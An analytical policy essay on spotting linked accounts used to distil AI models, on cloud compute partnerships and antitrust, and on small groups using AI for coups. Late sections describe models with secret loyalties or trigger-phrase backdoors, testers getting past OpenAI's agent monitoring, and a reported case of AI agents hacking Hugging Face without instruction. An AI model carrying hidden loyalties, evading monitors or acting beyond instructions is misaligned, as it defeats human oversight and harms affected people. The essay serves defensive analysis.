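A group can gain a model's abilities without assembling the chips for a large training run. It can open many accounts with the model's developer, divide its questions among them and collect the answers in one place. The answers might help with a cyberattack or serve as training data for another model (distillation). These linked accounts look separate but are run by or for the same party. Developers can usually read what each customer asks, so they are better placed than chip sellers or data centres to find them.

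### Why limits on each account fail

Suppose a developer allows each account 1,000 requests a day. A group that wants a million requests a day needs 1,000 accounts. If the developer halves the limit, the group needs 2,000 accounts, and every honest heavy user loses half their allowance. The lower limit raises the group's costs a little, since each account needs an email address and a way to pay, but if an account costs $5 to set up, another 1,000 cost $5,000.

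The developer could instead use an aggregation rule that applies the limit to the group's combined requests. To do that, it has to work out which accounts belong together.

### What connects two accounts

Payment details are the most direct evidence that accounts are linked. Two accounts that use the same bank card almost certainly have the same payer, but they may have different users. A university may pay for 300 researchers, and a reseller for thousands of unrelated customers.

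A shared network address shows that requests came through the same connection. Everyone in an office or a student residence may have the same public address, and so may unrelated customers of a VPN. An address at a rival AI company's headquarters is stronger evidence of a link, though an employee there may only be trying out a competitor's product.

Timing can show that one program is running several accounts. If account B starts whenever account A reaches its limit, and C starts whenever B does, something is probably passing work between them. Activity at the same times is weak evidence, because customers in one time zone work similar hours and many people try a new model on the day it comes out.

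Accounts may also share infrastructure, such as a rented server or an unusual software setting that shows up in the metadata (the technical information sent with each request). Unrelated customers often use the same popular software with its default settings, so a rare setting is much better evidence of a link than a common one.

Similar requests from different accounts suggest a common task. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, someone is probably collecting training data. Unrelated accounts can also send similar requests, because people copy prompts from tutorials and companies that compare models run the same public tests.

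Innocent users can share all five signals at once. If 200 students take a programming course, the university may pay for their accounts, they may all work on the campus network with the same software, and they will send similar questions the night before a deadline. A developer could correctly link these accounts, but banning them would be a mistake. At 50 requests each, the whole class would send only 10,000.

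The signals are also correlated, since a reseller that pays with one card probably runs all its accounts from the same servers. Linking accounts through a chain of shared signals could group thousands of unrelated users together, as happened with Bitcoin addresses.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account over the whole period, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to make much difference.

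| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Investigators need evidence both that the accounts belonged together and that a particular company was behind them. In DeepSeek's case, the payments and timing support the first conclusion and the metadata supports the second. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made its accounts harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved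 to it within 24 hours. Thousands of separate customers would be unlikely to switch in such a coordinated way, although many customers do try new models quickly.

None of the three companies had replied publicly or to journalists when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, though their silence is not an admission. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whether its "high confidence" is justified. It also competes with the accused companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it supports.

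There is some corroboration. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The three agencies' agreement strengthens the case, although they may have relied partly on the developers' own findings.

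Attributing accounts to the right company can change how serious a campaign looks. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model, though CNAS argues that it would exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude." More importantly, DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of the exchanges, while MiniMax had most of them. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it got between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset.

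CNAS also points out that the three campaigns used similar methods, and suggests that the companies may have coordinated, which would make them a coalition. But there is a simpler explanation for the similarity. Anthropic says the companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, and customers of the same services would tend to use the same methods. Evidence that the companies had shared Claude's answers with each other would make a much stronger case for coordination.

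### Later reports and other developers

Other developers have published less. According to CNAS, in February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming anyone, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that evasion methods were changing in response to its defences. In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior official had accused Moonshot of secretly using Fable, a more advanced Anthropic model, to build its Kimi K3.

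In a second report later in 2026, Anthropic made much larger claims, against at least seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone between May and July, over nine times the February total for all three companies. The article's other figures allow an estimate of how busy each account was, assuming that all of a company's accounts were active throughout.

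| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Almost 3 million on the busiest day | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | About 300,000 diverted customer requests in ten days | About 6 |

A programmer who uses Claude as a coding assistant can easily send a few hundred requests a day, so Zhipu's accounts probably would not have stood out individually, though Alibaba's might have. Moonshot's figure covers only questions that customers had put to its Kimi chatbot. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed these questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.

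The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* relays two further allegations that show the limits of account linking. MiniMax allegedly ran a proxy service through an undisclosed shell company, so the registered customer would have had no visible tie to MiniMax. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors. If so, it needed no accounts of its own, and a developer that found the vendors' accounts would still have to learn who the vendors' customers were.

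### Resellers between the user and the model

CNAS traces how requests travel from Chinese developers to American models. Five kinds of intermediary or host may handle these requests on the way, and each sees different information.

| Who handles the request | What they can see | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Nearly everything on its own service | It may see little of what customers do through a cloud company |
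| Cloud company that hosts the model | Nearly everything on its own platform | Promises of privacy to customers |
| Commercial routing service | Its users and their traffic | It has no duty to share this and earns money from volume |
| Routing software that the user runs | Everything, but only the user sees it | There is no outside company to ask |
| Transfer station | Varies from almost nothing to full requests | Its business depends on hiding its customers |

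Transfer stations resell unauthorised access to American models. Many of their customers just want help with coding or translation. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. A developer that linked all of those accounts would have found one reseller with many customers, and would still have to separate the distillation from the other requests. A company that bought access from three such resellers would look like three separate groups.

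Commercial routing services such as OpenRouter are legitimate businesses that give software makers one connection to many models, so that an app can choose the cheapest or switch if one fails. The model's developer may see only the routing service's account, and banning that account would cut off all the service's users. It might be better for the service to label each user's requests with a code instead of a name, as Seferis and Fist suggest for customers of compute providers.

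Amazon's cloud business makes a contractual promise that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Many business customers want this promise, but it prevents Anthropic from comparing requests made through Amazon with those made on its own service.

None of these intermediaries can completely hide the requests, because the model has to receive them in readable form. The content of requests is therefore especially useful for linking accounts when names, payments and addresses are false.

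### Estimating a group's size from its requests

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) proposes using the similarity of accounts' requests to estimate how many are working together. The paper addresses a privacy risk rather than distillation. Some services let a language model search a customer's private documents, and a user may try to find out whether a particular document is among them. To prevent this, the service can add random noise to its search scores.

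Several accounts can weaken this protection by asking the same question and averaging the answers, which cancels out some of the noise. If each account's privacy loss is at most ε, Burnat finds that the bound on the combined loss of *k* accounts is roughly √*k* × ε. With a limit of 1 per account, that bound is about 3.2 for ten accounts and 7.1 for 50, even though no account exceeds its own limit.

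A service can allow for this by setting stricter limits in advance. To keep a group of 100 accounts to a total of 1, it would set each account's limit at 0.1. This works badly against distillation, where there is no noise and the answers add up. To limit any group of 20,000 accounts to a million requests a month, a developer could allow each account only 50. The developer therefore has more need to find the actual groups.

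Burnat's estimator works in three steps:

1. It turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares these lists and links accounts that sent sufficiently similar requests within a set period. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.
3. It takes the number of accounts in the largest linked cluster as the size of the group.

Burnat tested the method on 30 simulated accounts with 100 requests each. Some trials had no coordinated group, and all the requests were random. In the others, a coordinated group of 2, 5, 10 or 20 accounts sent identical requests, slightly altered copies, or requests drawn from a set of five paraphrases.

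At a similarity threshold of 0.75, the method found a group in about 60 percent of the trials that had none. At 0.80, this false-alarm rate fell to 4 percent, and the method gave the exact size of the group in all 2,400 trials that had one.

These were easy cases, because the members of each group sent very similar requests. Burnat acknowledges that the method will miss a group whose requests are dissimilar enough. It might miss the customer questions that Moonshot allegedly diverted to Claude, since different customers would ask about different things.

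The simulation also provides little evidence of how many false alarms there would be in live traffic. The 4 percent figure is the chance of finding at least one false link among 30 unrelated accounts, which form 435 pairs, so the rate is about one false link per 10,700 pairs. At that rate, a service with a million accounts, which form about 500 billion pairs, would have some 47 million false links.

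The real number could be much higher or lower. Real customers use the same templates and ask about the same news, so innocent matches are more likely than among random requests. But real systems usually describe each request with many more numbers than the 32 Burnat used, which makes chance matches rarer. A developer would need to test the method on its own traffic, and would probably do best to compare only accounts that already share some other signal.

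### Sharing signals between developers

If a company splits 3 million requests evenly among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each developer sees only a million. By April 2026, the three had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with cloud companies and the authorities.

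CNAS wants a permanent industry forum, perhaps built on the existing Frontier Model Forum, in which members exchange hashes of suspicious requests. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, so two developers can tell that they received the same request without showing it to each other. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so the forum would need a type that gives similar codes for similar texts. Such codes reveal more about the request, and anyone who guesses a short request can calculate its code and check for a match.

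US law is unclear about how much the companies may share. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law gave such sharing some protection. Distillation may fall outside both, because it usually involves misusing a paid service rather than breaking into one. The Stored Communications Act also restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. It has an exception for protecting a provider's rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether this covers routine sharing across the industry. CNAS recommends official guidance that would allow companies to exchange account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts.

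Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one developer wrongly flags a small reseller and the others act on the report, the reseller could lose access to every major model in a day. The developers also compete with some of the customers they would be reporting on. A sensible safeguard would be to treat a shared signal as a reason to investigate and require each developer to find its own evidence before closing an account.

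### Checking who the customer is

Developers can also make accounts harder to obtain. If identity checks raised the cost of a usable fake account from $5 to $200, a network of 20,000 would cost $4 million instead of $100,000. A large AI company could still afford that, but it would have to pay again each time the developer closed the accounts.

Customer checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. The three US agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams. A shell company can also have genuine papers. The ownership limits in Anthropic's terms depend on the same information as the checks, so a false answer about who owns a customer defeats both the checks and the limits.

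Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts came most often through these routes. These checks also burden people whom developers want to help. A student without a credit card or a researcher whose employer the developer doesn't know may wait longer for access or give up. Safety researchers may have particular trouble because they often test a model by sending thousands of similar prompts, which looks a lot like distillation.

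It seems reasonable to ask ordinary users for little proof of identity, and to ask for more from those who want to use a model at very large volumes or to access its most dangerous functions. Developers already screen users in restricted-access programmes. Full identity checks for everyone would create large stores of passports and payment records, and could deter people such as journalists and dissidents who have good reason to stay anonymous.

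Inspecting requests also intrudes on privacy, and it can affect people who never chose to deal with the developer. The Free Press Journal reports that questions users had typed into Kimi ended up on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic then publicly described some of them, including one from a user it thought was probably connected to the Chinese military. If the allegation is true, Moonshot was responsible for diverting the questions, but the case shows how much a developer can learn while looking for linked accounts.

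### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered penalties for the companies behind such campaigns. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dates from 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to CNAS. Huizenga also offered its text as an amendment to a larger bill. Huizenga's bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), urged the government to pass it. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it.

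The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would require the State Department to assess which foreign entities are extracting the abilities of closed American models and publish a list of them, according to *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) by FDD Action, which supports the bill. Those entities could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List. The bill also defines fraudulent account networks and provides for sharing good practice with industry, according to PolicySoup's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

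CNAS warned in June that putting a company on the Entity List might not stop American companies from giving it access to their models, because export rules did not clearly cover access over the internet. It therefore wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act as well. Even with both laws, a developer could refuse a listed company only if it recognised which accounts belonged to that company.

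The critics cited in a Taiwanese news article, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that a developer can change at any time. They would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add explicit protection for open-source work and safety research. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list, so that the list doesn't depend only on what AI companies report.

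That last change seems especially worthwhile. Developers now judge for themselves whether accounts belong together and who runs them. When they are wrong, a customer usually loses access, but under the bill the same mistake could lead to sanctions against a company. A more modest bill of 22 October 2026 might help with the evidence. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it would have NIST, the US standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting them.

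## Announced partnerships that pool compute

Some cloud companies and AI developers that pool compute announce their partnerships in press releases, often with the sums involved, so they are easy to find. It is harder to work out who controls the compute, because the companies rarely announce who gets the chips in a shortage or who may copy the model.

These partnerships usually go further than an ordinary rental, which doesn't make a cloud company and an AI developer a coalition. The cloud company may invest in the developer on condition that the developer spends much of the money buying computing time from it. It may become the developer's only supplier, gain a board seat or a right to be consulted, or build a data centre for the developer's sole use.

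Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips. It reserves 40,000 for one developer and 35,000 for another, and uses 15,000 for its own models. It also owns a fifth of each developer, without voting rights. An authority that reviewed either contract alone would see a minority stake and less than half of the chips. But the two contracts and the company's own use leave only 10,000 chips for everyone else, and the cloud company profits if either developer succeeds. A 50 percent ownership test would treat the three companies as separate.

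### What the FTC found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide documents about three partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which also gathers these figures from public reports:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to spend on cloud services |
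|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the latest investment |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this arrangement circular spending, because much of the investment returns to the cloud company as revenue. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of it on the company's computing, which costs $2 billion to supply, the company has paid a net $3 billion for a $4 billion stake. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

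The cloud companies gained influence in several ways. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

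Some partnerships covered much more than computing time. At least one let engineers spend most of their time working with the other company. Several gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to test it or sell products based on it. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. This is distillation, done under a contract rather than through fake accounts. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Microsoft had never owned a majority of OpenAI, but it could apparently carry on without it.

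FTC staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law or that the partnerships had harmed competition. They identified three risks to watch:

- other developers could lose access to computing power and skilled staff;
- the partners could find it harder to switch cloud companies;
- cloud companies could learn secrets that help them compete with their own partners.

Lina Khan, the chair at the time, went further in an FTC press release, saying the study showed how such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Two other commissioners dissented from part of the decision (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

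The terms that matter most for control can remain secret even when a partnership is well known. To protect trade secrets, the FTC often withheld which partnership contained which term, so outsiders know that a cloud company planned to train on its partner's outputs, but not which company.

### Reviews by competition authorities

Competition authorities have mostly examined such deals one at a time, as possible mergers. In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened separate inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and closed both before the FTC study appeared. Germany's authority found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection fell below the country's thresholds for merger review. French officials have opened inquiries into AI investments and raided premises in a separate investigation of the graphics chip market.

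The OECD warned in November 2025 that many agreements in this industry include investments too small to trigger merger review. It had found no completed enforcement action directly about the AI infrastructure supply chain. Several countries have given their authorities power to review deals below the usual thresholds. This power helps with individual deals, but an authority would still have to examine all of a supplier's contracts together to see how little capacity they left for others.

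In 2024, the FTC and the US Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026, they asked for comments on possible new ones.

### Who holds the chips in one partnership

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic shows how multiple parties can have a claim to the same hardware. Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium, which customers can use only through its cloud. The terms below were public by January 2025 and may have changed since.

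| Role | Who has it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon | It designs the chips and keeps them for its own cloud |
| Operator | Amazon | It runs the data centres |
| Holder of reserved capacity | Anthropic, to an unknown extent | It agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion over five years |
| User | Anthropic | It trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's chips |
| User of the finished model | Amazon's cloud customers | Companies such as DoorDash build products on Claude |

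Anthropic has committed to spend money on computing time from Amazon, but this doesn't tell us how many chips Amazon must reserve for it. If demand suddenly doubled, Anthropic might have first claim on 100,000 chips or might have to wait with everyone else.

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and also helps Amazon design future ones, which makes the partnership closer to a coalition than a simple rental.

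### Reading the terms that confer control

An outsider who wants to know how much control a deal creates could look for six terms.

| Term | What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Whether each side may deal with others, and for which products | A sole supplier can limit how fast its customer grows |
| Priority in a shortage | Whose jobs run first | The favoured party can pull ahead without buying more chips |
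| Power to cut off | Who can suspend service, why, and with how much notice | The threat may influence decisions that the contract does not mention |
| Access to weights | Who may copy, run or modify the model | A partner with a copy and enough chips can continue alone |
| Duration | When the contract and each restriction end | A long reservation can keep out later competitors |
| Exit | What it costs to leave, and who keeps the data and models | A customer may be unable to leave even after the contract ends |

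The terms also need rechecking as a partnership grows. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, the antitrust lawyer Rishi Satia warns that a restriction can be reasonable when a venture begins but become hard to justify later. His colleague Minna Naranjo recommends limiting exclusivity to a set period, product or group of customers, and letting customers retrieve their data afterwards.

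By these measures, Anthropic's dependence on Amazon looks moderate. Amazon described itself as Anthropic's "primary" cloud provider, whereas Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive provider. Anthropic also had a contract with Google and has since rented chips from xAI. Amazon could therefore slow Anthropic's work by suspending service, but probably not stop it.

Leaving would still be expensive. Amazon's software for its Trainium chips doesn't work with other companies' chips, so Anthropic would have to rewrite part of its software to switch. Leaving could also be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

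The published terms don't settle who has priority in a shortage or whether Amazon may copy Claude's weights for its own purposes. The answers could change the assessment more than the rest of the contract.

### Developers who test each other's models

A safety collaboration can involve the same companies on very different terms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several possible forms, including joint tests, shared accident reports, pooled compute for safety work, and agreements to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tried joint testing in 2025 with a pilot evaluation of each other's models.

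Suppose two developers each lend 2,000 chips for six months to test one another's models, and smaller developers may use the same equipment. Each developer can keep its weights on its own servers and let the other send requests. Both get the results at the same time, and either can leave and take its chips back. The arrangement would give neither developer much control over the other, and it might let a small developer run tests it could never afford alone.

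The answers would change if the two developers used the 4,000 chips to train a joint model, shared the weights with each other and kept everyone else out, even if they called the work safety research. An investigator could check the job records to see whether the chips were running tests or training.

Agreed pauses are harder to judge. Two companies that agree to delay their models may prevent an accident, but they also protect each other from competition during the delay. Felstead counts restrictions on output among the main antitrust concerns, and argues that fear of a lawsuit may deter useful cooperation even if the companies would win. A pause seems easier to defend if a published test triggers it and an outside evaluator can end it.

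AI companies already cooperate to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members include Meta and all five companies in the FTC's study. Felstead notes that few details are public about how members share information. Publishing the categories of information they exchange would help outsiders tell safety warnings from commercial secrets, without revealing the warnings themselves.

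### A European pool

Governments can pool compute too. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) propose preparing Europe's data centres to train frontier models together. Most of Europe's clusters are too small to train a frontier model alone. They estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100 equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States.

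The American figure is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's use alone, so RAND probably counts a narrower set of facilities. The gap between the two continents is still clearly large. Pooling would not add chips, but Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect it to help because power companies are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one very large one, and because more countries would share the benefits of hosting them. The pool could build on EuroHPC, through which European countries already share supercomputers.

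The pool would use the same training methods that could hide a run split between several providers. A monitoring system might therefore flag the pool as suspicious, but a public register of its members and sites would quickly explain the traffic.

Each member's power to cut off its compute would be the most delicate term of the agreement. Suppose three countries contributed 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000 chips to a training run that needed 100,000 at once. Any one of them could stop the run by withdrawing, because losing even the smallest contribution would leave only 90,000 chips. A rule that members must finish a run they have started would reduce this risk, but governments might not accept it during a national emergency.

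The members would also have to agree on who gets the finished weights. If every member received a copy, each could continue alone after leaving, but if the weights stayed at one site, its host country could shut the others out. Sharing computing time in proportion to the chips contributed would leave little for small countries and universities, which a public pool might be expected to help.

### Does pooling help small developers?

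Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel now at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that data centres and AI research are expensive and that no single company necessarily has all the skills and equipment it needs (*Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, 2026). Companies that share the cost can build capacity or run experiments that none of them would pay for alone. He adds that if unclear rules deter companies from collaborating, the products they would have made together never reach the public.

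He wants the authorities to presume that research ventures, new data centres, safety testing and some information sharing are lawful. He would exclude from this presumption agreements on prices, output, wages or customers, as well as access rules that shut out rivals without a technical or investment reason. These categories are sensible, but an authority would usually need to see the contract to know whether the presumption covers a partnership.

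There is some evidence that the market for models is competitive. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80 percent. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at one or more price levels rose from two to eight.

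AI developers' suppliers are much more concentrated than the developers themselves. The OECD cites 2023 figures showing that three companies held 74 percent of the cloud market and Nvidia held 90 percent of the market for graphics chips. Dozens of developers can compete fiercely while depending on the same few suppliers, so falling prices don't show that a new developer could rent enough chips to catch up with the leaders.

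The FTC's documents contain signs of that problem. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for short periods. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. But chips were scarce almost everywhere at the time, so the partnerships may not have caused the shortage. In a note to the OECD, a business group warns that intervening without evidence of specific harm could deter innovation and delay new entrants.

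### Evidence that would settle it

Authorities could start by comparing waiting times at cloud companies with and without large partnerships. Suppose the wait to rent 1,000 chips rose from two months to five after one company signed a partnership, and from two months to four over the same period at a similar company without one. A general shortage would explain two of the three extra months, and the partnership might explain the third. Authorities could compare prices in the same way.

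They would also need to know whether the deal created new capacity. If a partnership paid for 50,000 additional chips and reserved only those, other customers lost nothing. If the cloud company had already planned to install the same chips for general use, other customers lost access to all 50,000. Investment plans from before the deal would help distinguish the two cases.

Internal records could show whether a cloud company used its partner's secrets to build a competing product, or whether a developer tried to leave and found it too expensive. For safety collaborations and public pools, the useful evidence is simply who received computing time, how much, and for what work. A pool helped small developers if they received hours that they could not have bought elsewhere, but the claim that it widened access would be hard to defend if nearly all the hours went to its largest members.

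Most of this information is private. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports that participants considered openness about access conditions important for keeping the market competitive. Authorities could require large suppliers to report each year how much capacity they had reserved, for whom and for how long, and the authorities could publish only the totals. A supplier with 90 percent of its chips committed to a few partners would then stand out, even if each contract had looked unremarkable when signed.

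## Small groups inside one company or government

Chip sellers, data centres and competition authorities usually treat an organisation as one party. Suppose three executives at an AI company secretly use 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, along with its best unreleased model, for their own project. The company still has 100,000 chips and the same owners, contracts and cloud account, so no aggregation rule gives a different result. Even an agreement test would miss the executives, because it adds up what each party holds, and everything they use belongs to their employer.

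In a defence ministry, a minister and two generals could take control of a military model. Secrecy laws would then keep most outsiders from seeing the records.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, sets out the main reason to worry about such groups. The argument starts from the fact that many people can stop a coup by refusing to take part. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but an elite KGB unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

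Their next premise is that AI systems could do these people's work, so a plotter might need only the few who control the systems.

The systems would also have to obey the plotters. A head of state could arrange this openly by ordering that military AI follow his personal instructions. Insiders at a developer could do it secretly by training a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that over 60 percent of US federal employees use AI daily, so a hidden loyalty in a popular model could affect many parts of a government. If such a model helped build its successor, it might also pass the loyalty on.

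The remaining premise is that a few people may have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A developer's leaders can use a new model before anyone outside the company and give their own projects more computing power than any customer could buy. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between internal and public models could grow.

A group might need only one of these advantages. Exclusive use of a model that plans and hacks better than any rival's might be enough, even if the model had no hidden loyalty to the group. An army of obedient machines might also be enough, even if everyone had equally good models.

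### Objections and replies

Sceptics can point out that a plotter would be risking everything on AI that may not be reliable enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. The incident suggests that AI can replace some skilled hackers, but also that a plotter would find it risky to rely on. Supporters of the argument reply that safeguards must be in place before the systems become reliable, because once they are, the people who control them could block any new rules.

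Rival companies and governments would have powerful AI too, and could resist. This is a good objection if the plotters' model is a month ahead of the others, but it is weaker if the lead is two years. It also barely applies to a head of state, who already commands the country's army.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that secret loyalties may be easier to stop than AI that develops harmful goals by itself. A secret loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to exist in another's, so the second model could help check the first. Few people are plausible beneficiaries, and investigators need to expose each one only once. Investigators could also concentrate on conversations between people and the model instead of checking everything it produces. These advantages help considerably against an outside attacker, but much less if the plotters run the company and can delete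 the conversations.

Sharing exclusive access is the obvious way to remedy it, but can also help criminals, which is why developers restrict some dangerous functions to approved customers. A compromise would be to give the strongest models to a few bodies that can check one another, such as a legislature's auditors and a public safety institute, before anyone uses them for sensitive government work.

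### Records of chips and model use

A log of who used which model, for what job and on how many chips could expose the three executives directly. In a 30-day month, the company's 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for only 64.8 million, the missing 7.2 million are equivalent to 10,000 chips running all month. Those chips may have been idle, and the data centre's power meters would help to check whether they were.

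The company's system administrators could switch the log off or edit it, and executives could order them to. The security team, which normally reads the log, often reports to the same executives. To make edits detectable, the company can give each entry a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so that changing an old entry also changes every later hash. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every day, it can't secretly alter earlier entries, and the auditor learns nothing about its work. Hashes don't reveal jobs that were never logged, so the comparison with chip-hours is still necessary.

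Testers have found weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring systems. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR tester had at Anthropic in March. Those tests were about misbehaving agents, but an executive who can give orders to the monitoring team may not need a technical weakness to avoid detection.

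### Approval by several people

The company could require three of nine senior staff to approve any large internal job or any new copy of the model's weights. If the three executives are among the nine, they can approve their own project every time. If the company instead draws three approvers at random for each request, the chance of drawing those three is 1 in 84. But if the executives resubmitted the request 50 times, they would have about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the company has to keep a refusal in force even when someone renames the project.

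Whoever appoints the approvers or can declare an emergency can defeat this check. In a company, this is often the chief executive, so the board should choose some of the approvers and read the list of refusals and emergency exceptions itself.

A head of state may be able to dismiss the people whose approval he needs or who would review the records. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

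### Testing a model for hidden loyalties

Kwon and colleagues, as summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, define a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this. In the simplest kind, the model takes one planned action when a trigger appears, such as a secret phrase. In the most flexible kind, the model constantly looks for opportunities and chooses its own actions.

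A trigger of eight random letters could be any of about 209 billion strings, so an auditor who tried a million of them would almost certainly miss it. An auditor has many more chances to see a flexible loyalty at work, but each action may look like an ordinary mistake or a matter of opinion.

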